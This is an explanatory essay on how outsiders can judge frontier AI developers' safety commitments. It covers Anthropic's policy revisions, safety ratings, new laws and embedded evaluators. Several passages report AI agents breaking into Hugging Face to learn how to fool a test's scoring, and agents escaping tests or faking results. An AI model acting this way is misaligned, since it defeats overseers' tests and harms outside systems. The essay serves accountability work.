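Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. The standard originally excluded only one kind of insider from the threats Anthropic had to defend against: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees under the control of a capable government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

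Anthropic reasoned that the standard did not need to cover them. The biological danger it had in mind involves many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

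The larger change came on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. The policy now requires a delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

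- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safety or delay until it can.

In the situation between these, at least one rival is close behind and careless. No delay is required then, although that is when competitive pressure would be greatest.

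The rewrite also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, obtain outside review of some of these reports, and keep a public list of safety goals. If an argument about competitors' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report.

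Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. The table lists some of the changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | No new duty |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
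| 3.3 | May 26 | Raises the level of expertise a model must supply to reach the threshold for novel biological weapons, but counts weapons as harmful as COVID-19 as well as far worse ones | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts a public report | Tighter |

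### Why revision can be healthy

The first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist. In 2023, Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined. Its first policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model showed a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024, the company decided that this level of ability did not require ASL-3 safeguards and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Keeping the old rule would have directed effort at a risk that did not warrant it.

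Better evidence can also make a threshold harder to use. Anthropic's models began to pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models become available before such studies finish.

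The argument about rivals is strongest for the most expensive safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable governments' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If one careful developer stopped development because it could not reach that level of security, and the others continued, dangerous models would still appear, and the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved.

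A company that can't keep a promise also does better to withdraw it openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but thought this showed more integrity than silently breaking them later.

### Why it can be erosion

A safety rule barely restricts a developer until it is about to apply, so a company that relaxes each rule at that point never has to accept the restrictions. If a security team spends months preparing for a requirement and managers remove it the week before it takes effect, the team may reasonably expect managers to drop the next difficult requirement too, and put less work into meeting it. This is close to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

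Anthropic cited the risk that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued when it removed its rule, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause at least keeps the normal requirements in force until a rival acts. But if every developer makes its caution depend on the others', one careless company can release them all from their commitments.

Anthropic's experience also supports firm rules. According to its own assessment, the need to meet the ASL-3 standard led it to develop increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological content. Its new safety goals are not binding, though it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. This was an achievement, but the company did not have to give up a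 launch to meet the goal.

The law may also encourage looser wording. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer's lawyer would therefore have good reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties, so breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might not break the law.

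### Four questions about a revision

An outsider can ask the same four questions about any change:

- Did it come before or after the rule would have applied?
- Did it make the rule tighter or looser?
- Did the company publish the evidence for it?
- Who approved it?

A policy revision shortly before a model launch means little unless the revised rule was about to affect that launch, because developers revise their policies and release models so often. Suppose a company revises its policy five times a year and releases a major model every 60 days. Even if the dates are unrelated, there is about a 74 percent chance that at least one of the year's revisions will fall within the two weeks before a release.

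Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 does poorly on these questions. The change loosened the rule just before it first applied, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Anthropic published a plausible argument for the change but no evidence of whether it could have met the old standard. The changelog does not record who approved the change. An assessment showing that Anthropic already met the old standard would remove most of the suspicion. Without one, the change looks more like erosion than learning, although its practical effect may have been small.

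The 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned behaviour and explain how it had mitigated them. Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, removed the threshold. Some of the substance remained, since Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 and the new policy calls for similar analysis in its regular risk reports.

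The rewrite loosened the rules for stopping and tightened those for disclosure. Stricter disclosure does not make up for looser stopping rules, because a company can report a danger to the public and still proceed with the model. Anthropic explained its reasons at length and admitted that parts of its earlier strategy had failed. But its claim that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe is a forecast, and it did not estimate how long a pause might last or how much of its lead it would lose.

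Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. This gives people outside management a say, but Anthropic does not have to publish the board's reasons or the trust's advice. Anthropic handled this change much more openly than the one in May 2025, but the constraint it gave up this time was far more important.

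### A threshold that Anthropic moved and then met

Version 3.0 set a new threshold for automated research, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic redefined the threshold on July 8, 2026. It is now met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of a doubled pace, a measure of progress that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold.

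The July text also excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other inputs have slowed. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement. The exclusion made the threshold harder to reach just before it might have mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July 15, a week later, had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

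On November 10, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. To its credit, the company did not wait for firmer evidence, though two days later Zinner found no announcement on its policy page. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

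The determination makes Anthropic's view of its rivals more important. If it has clear evidence that none of them is close to a highly capable model, its policy requires a delay until it can argue that the risk is contained. That requirement does not apply if it thinks a rival is close. The next revision may also be stricter about keeping humans in charge of frontier development. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company wrote in an earlier filing that it was considering such a change.

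### Text and conduct

The text of a framework does not show whether the developer followed it. For example, comparing versions of Anthropic's policy would not have revealed that its biological filters did not run on its contractor platforms for 11 months.

A company can also be more cautious than its rules require. In late November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive still opposed stopping development altogether, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable". A halt to general release is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. To judge when the halt should end, outsiders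 would need written, dated conditions for resuming releases.

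## What outsiders can observe

Most of the candidate signs are harder to see from outside than a change to a published framework. The table sorts them by the widest group that can normally see them. The sorting is rough because companies differ in what they publish and evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them.

| Who can see it | Signs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Looser frameworks, late or thinner system cards, exits of well-known safety staff, some outside testing periods | The company's reasons, and whatever it chose not to publish |
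| Regulators | Serious incidents and, in California, summaries of the risks from internal use | Near misses that fall short of the legal definition |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal test results, monitoring records, transcripts of what models did | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Management only | Staff surveys, exceptions, overdue corrective actions, overruled objections, staff's own near misses, turnover and empty posts | Problems that staff keep to themselves |

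The foam losses before Columbia and the simulator result before the 737 MAX crashes would belong near the bottom of this table. The top row is mostly what companies write about themselves, and most public ratings depend on those accounts.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of these ratings. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: information sharing (10 indicators), current harms (9), risk assessment (6), and safety frameworks, governance and "existential safety" (4 each). Existential safety means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

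The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, mainly from company documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ 2.3.

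| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the report's text still gives it a C+ in one place. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer since the previous edition, and either change could have moved the score that far. xAI's fall is larger, but this was also the first time the company failed to answer the survey, so some of the fall may reflect missing information.

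One indicator, which covers whether employees can safely report concerns, comes close to measuring safety culture. It is based on leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat the absence of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

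### Other trackers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores only the text of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues checked 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means companies could close much of the gap with known methods. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

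Risk culture is one of six parts of SaferAI's governance score, and it includes the example leaders set and whether staff can speak up. But developers earn credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality or whether they keep it, so a developer can score points by promising a reporting channel that its staff distrust. The scores are probably more useful for spotting when a developer drops a promise from a new version of its framework.

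Other trackers vary in how current they are:

- **AI Lab Watch**, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated what leading developers did to avert catastrophic risks. When the institute compiled its July 2026 index, the latest update dated from September 15, 2025, before most of the events that matter here.
- **The Midas Project**, a watchdog group, graded companies on whether they had published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its Watchtower logs changes to companies' policies, which is useful when a company edits a page without announcing it.
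- **Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index** measures disclosure, not safety. In its December 2025 edition the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024. Some of that fall comes from new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Agreement among the trackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share material. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks, AI Lab Watch's records of safety research, and Stanford's safety benchmarks.

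### The index and the July breach

The July 2026 index stopped collecting evidence 38 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it a small natural test of what outsiders can observe. The index lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C but ranked it first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had the same letter grade.

Neither result gave much warning. The overall drop was tiny, and the area in which OpenAI led mostly covered tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development. Good marks for one safeguard were little evidence about another, as with the injury rate at Texas City. An OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet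 about a week before the index's cut-off, but the institute could not have known that.

The written comments were more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had finished outside testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The Institute had identified the period before release as a weak spot, though it did not predict the breach, which happened during a test. It could make this criticism only because OpenAI had disclosed the order of events, which no other company had done.

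One case is weak evidence, because even if grades had nothing to do with breaches, a breached company picked at random from the nine would rank in the top two 22 percent of the time. It also became public in 2026 that models from all four of the highest-rated companies had hacked real systems during tests. The ratings may be worthless as warnings, or the highest-rated companies may have the most capable models, test them hardest and disclose more of what goes wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require defining a breach in advance, adjusting for the number of test runs and following the grades for years, because two editions a year, each covering nine companies, produce only 18 observations.

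### What laws make visible

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. As enacted in 2025, it also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and to send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The public will see much less, because the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the office's annual reports, due from 2027, will contain only anonymized totals.

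Most of the events the law defines as critical safety incidents are also lagging indicators. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it causes death or injury. One provision could capture a near miss. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July breach qualified.

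SB 53 protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with directors at least quarterly. But these protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A product engineer, or a contractor who rates a model's answers, would have to rely on other laws.

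New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline helps only after someone notices an incident, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice one.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, could reveal more about safety culture. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law with such a requirement. The institute's reviewers welcomed the requirement but warned that it would matter only with rigorous enforcement.

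Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office (within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report violations of the AI Act.

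These laws mainly provide regulators with information from management. None of them appears to require a company to publish its exceptions, its overdue corrective actions or a staff survey.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months, could see some of what the laws leave out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

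*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

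Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank examiners have legal powers and the bank did not invite them.

METR has shown it will publish unwelcome conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages redacted from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

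METR's heavily redacted November report on AI progress at Anthropic shows the limits of what outsiders can observe. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the October categories, though METR could publish a table of what it was and was not able to discuss. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied in a letter dated December 4, declining to supply the full report and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Outsiders can rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check that judgment.

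### Narrower access at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine selected alignment tests, transcripts and a few models. OpenAI must approve the evaluators but does not pay them. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a prototype of that kind was behind most of the activity in the July breach. The board's Safety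 and Security Committee does receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

The most important term for safety culture is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If five engineers say that managers cut a test short to meet a launch date, but the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm it and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI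 from rumours, but it also gives management some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, and he welcomes the choice of evaluators. The pilot's terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already drawn on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it found that no undisclosed redaction affected its important conclusions.

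Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. So far, outsiders can judge evaluators' access more easily than their influence. An early test of influence would be whether OpenAI or Anthropic changes a training or release plan because of an evaluator's findings.

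### The August investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much scope limits what outsiders can observe. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. It lists June 26 to July 13 as the dates in scope, but according to Forlini, the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied focused on July 7 to 13.

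Within that scope, they identified 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They also corrected a common account of the motive. The agents already knew how to produce the test's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system into accepting them.

But the investigators studied the agents rather than the company. Their report does not settle why the May observations did not reach OpenAI's leaders, or how executives weighed the two employees' emails. Both questions would be central to an inquiry into safety culture, and OpenAI remains the main source on the first.

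METR has since asked companies to track such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the worst ones. It had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. To explain the human decisions, investigators would also need e-mails, meeting records and confidential interviews, as the Columbia board had.

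### Auditing the whole organization

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits that would cover such decisions. They define four assurance levels according to how much an auditor relies on the company's word. The first matches the best practice in AI as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second requires more confidential information and a fuller look at the organization, and is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels in practice.

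The timing of checks would depend on how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use software to detect changes in settings. The software might have found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were not running.

Auditors who depend on a company for income may be reluctant to criticize it. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, and standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient firm.

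### When companies know what counts

Companies can game public ratings just as managers can game refinery targets. The AI Safety Index includes an indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and it gave companies without a framework some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". Gaming isn't always harmful, since a developer that publishes a whistleblowing policy only to raise its grade still gives its staff a policy to cite. It does harm when a good grade replaces further scrutiny.

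Unannounced checks are harder to game than visits announced a month ahead, which would mostly show how well the company had prepared. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by testing the cars on ordinary roads. An evaluator already inside an AI developer could similarly choose a day at random, ask for that week's exceptions and check whether the corresponding safeguards were running.

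Rotating the measures also helps. Suppose an auditor publishes a list of 50 possible checks and draws 5 at random each quarter. A company that neglects 10 of the 50 has a 69 percent chance that at least one of them is drawn in the first quarter, and about 90 percent within two. Publishing the list is fair to the company because it knows everything that might be checked, even though it can't predict which checks will be drawn. The results aren't comparable from quarter to quarter, so the auditor should also repeat a few fixed measures every time.

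Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures, not just confirm the company's. Management can respond by limiting what auditors see, so refusals are worth counting. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declined a growing share of comparable requests in later assessments, outsiders would have a warning sign that did not come from OpenAI.
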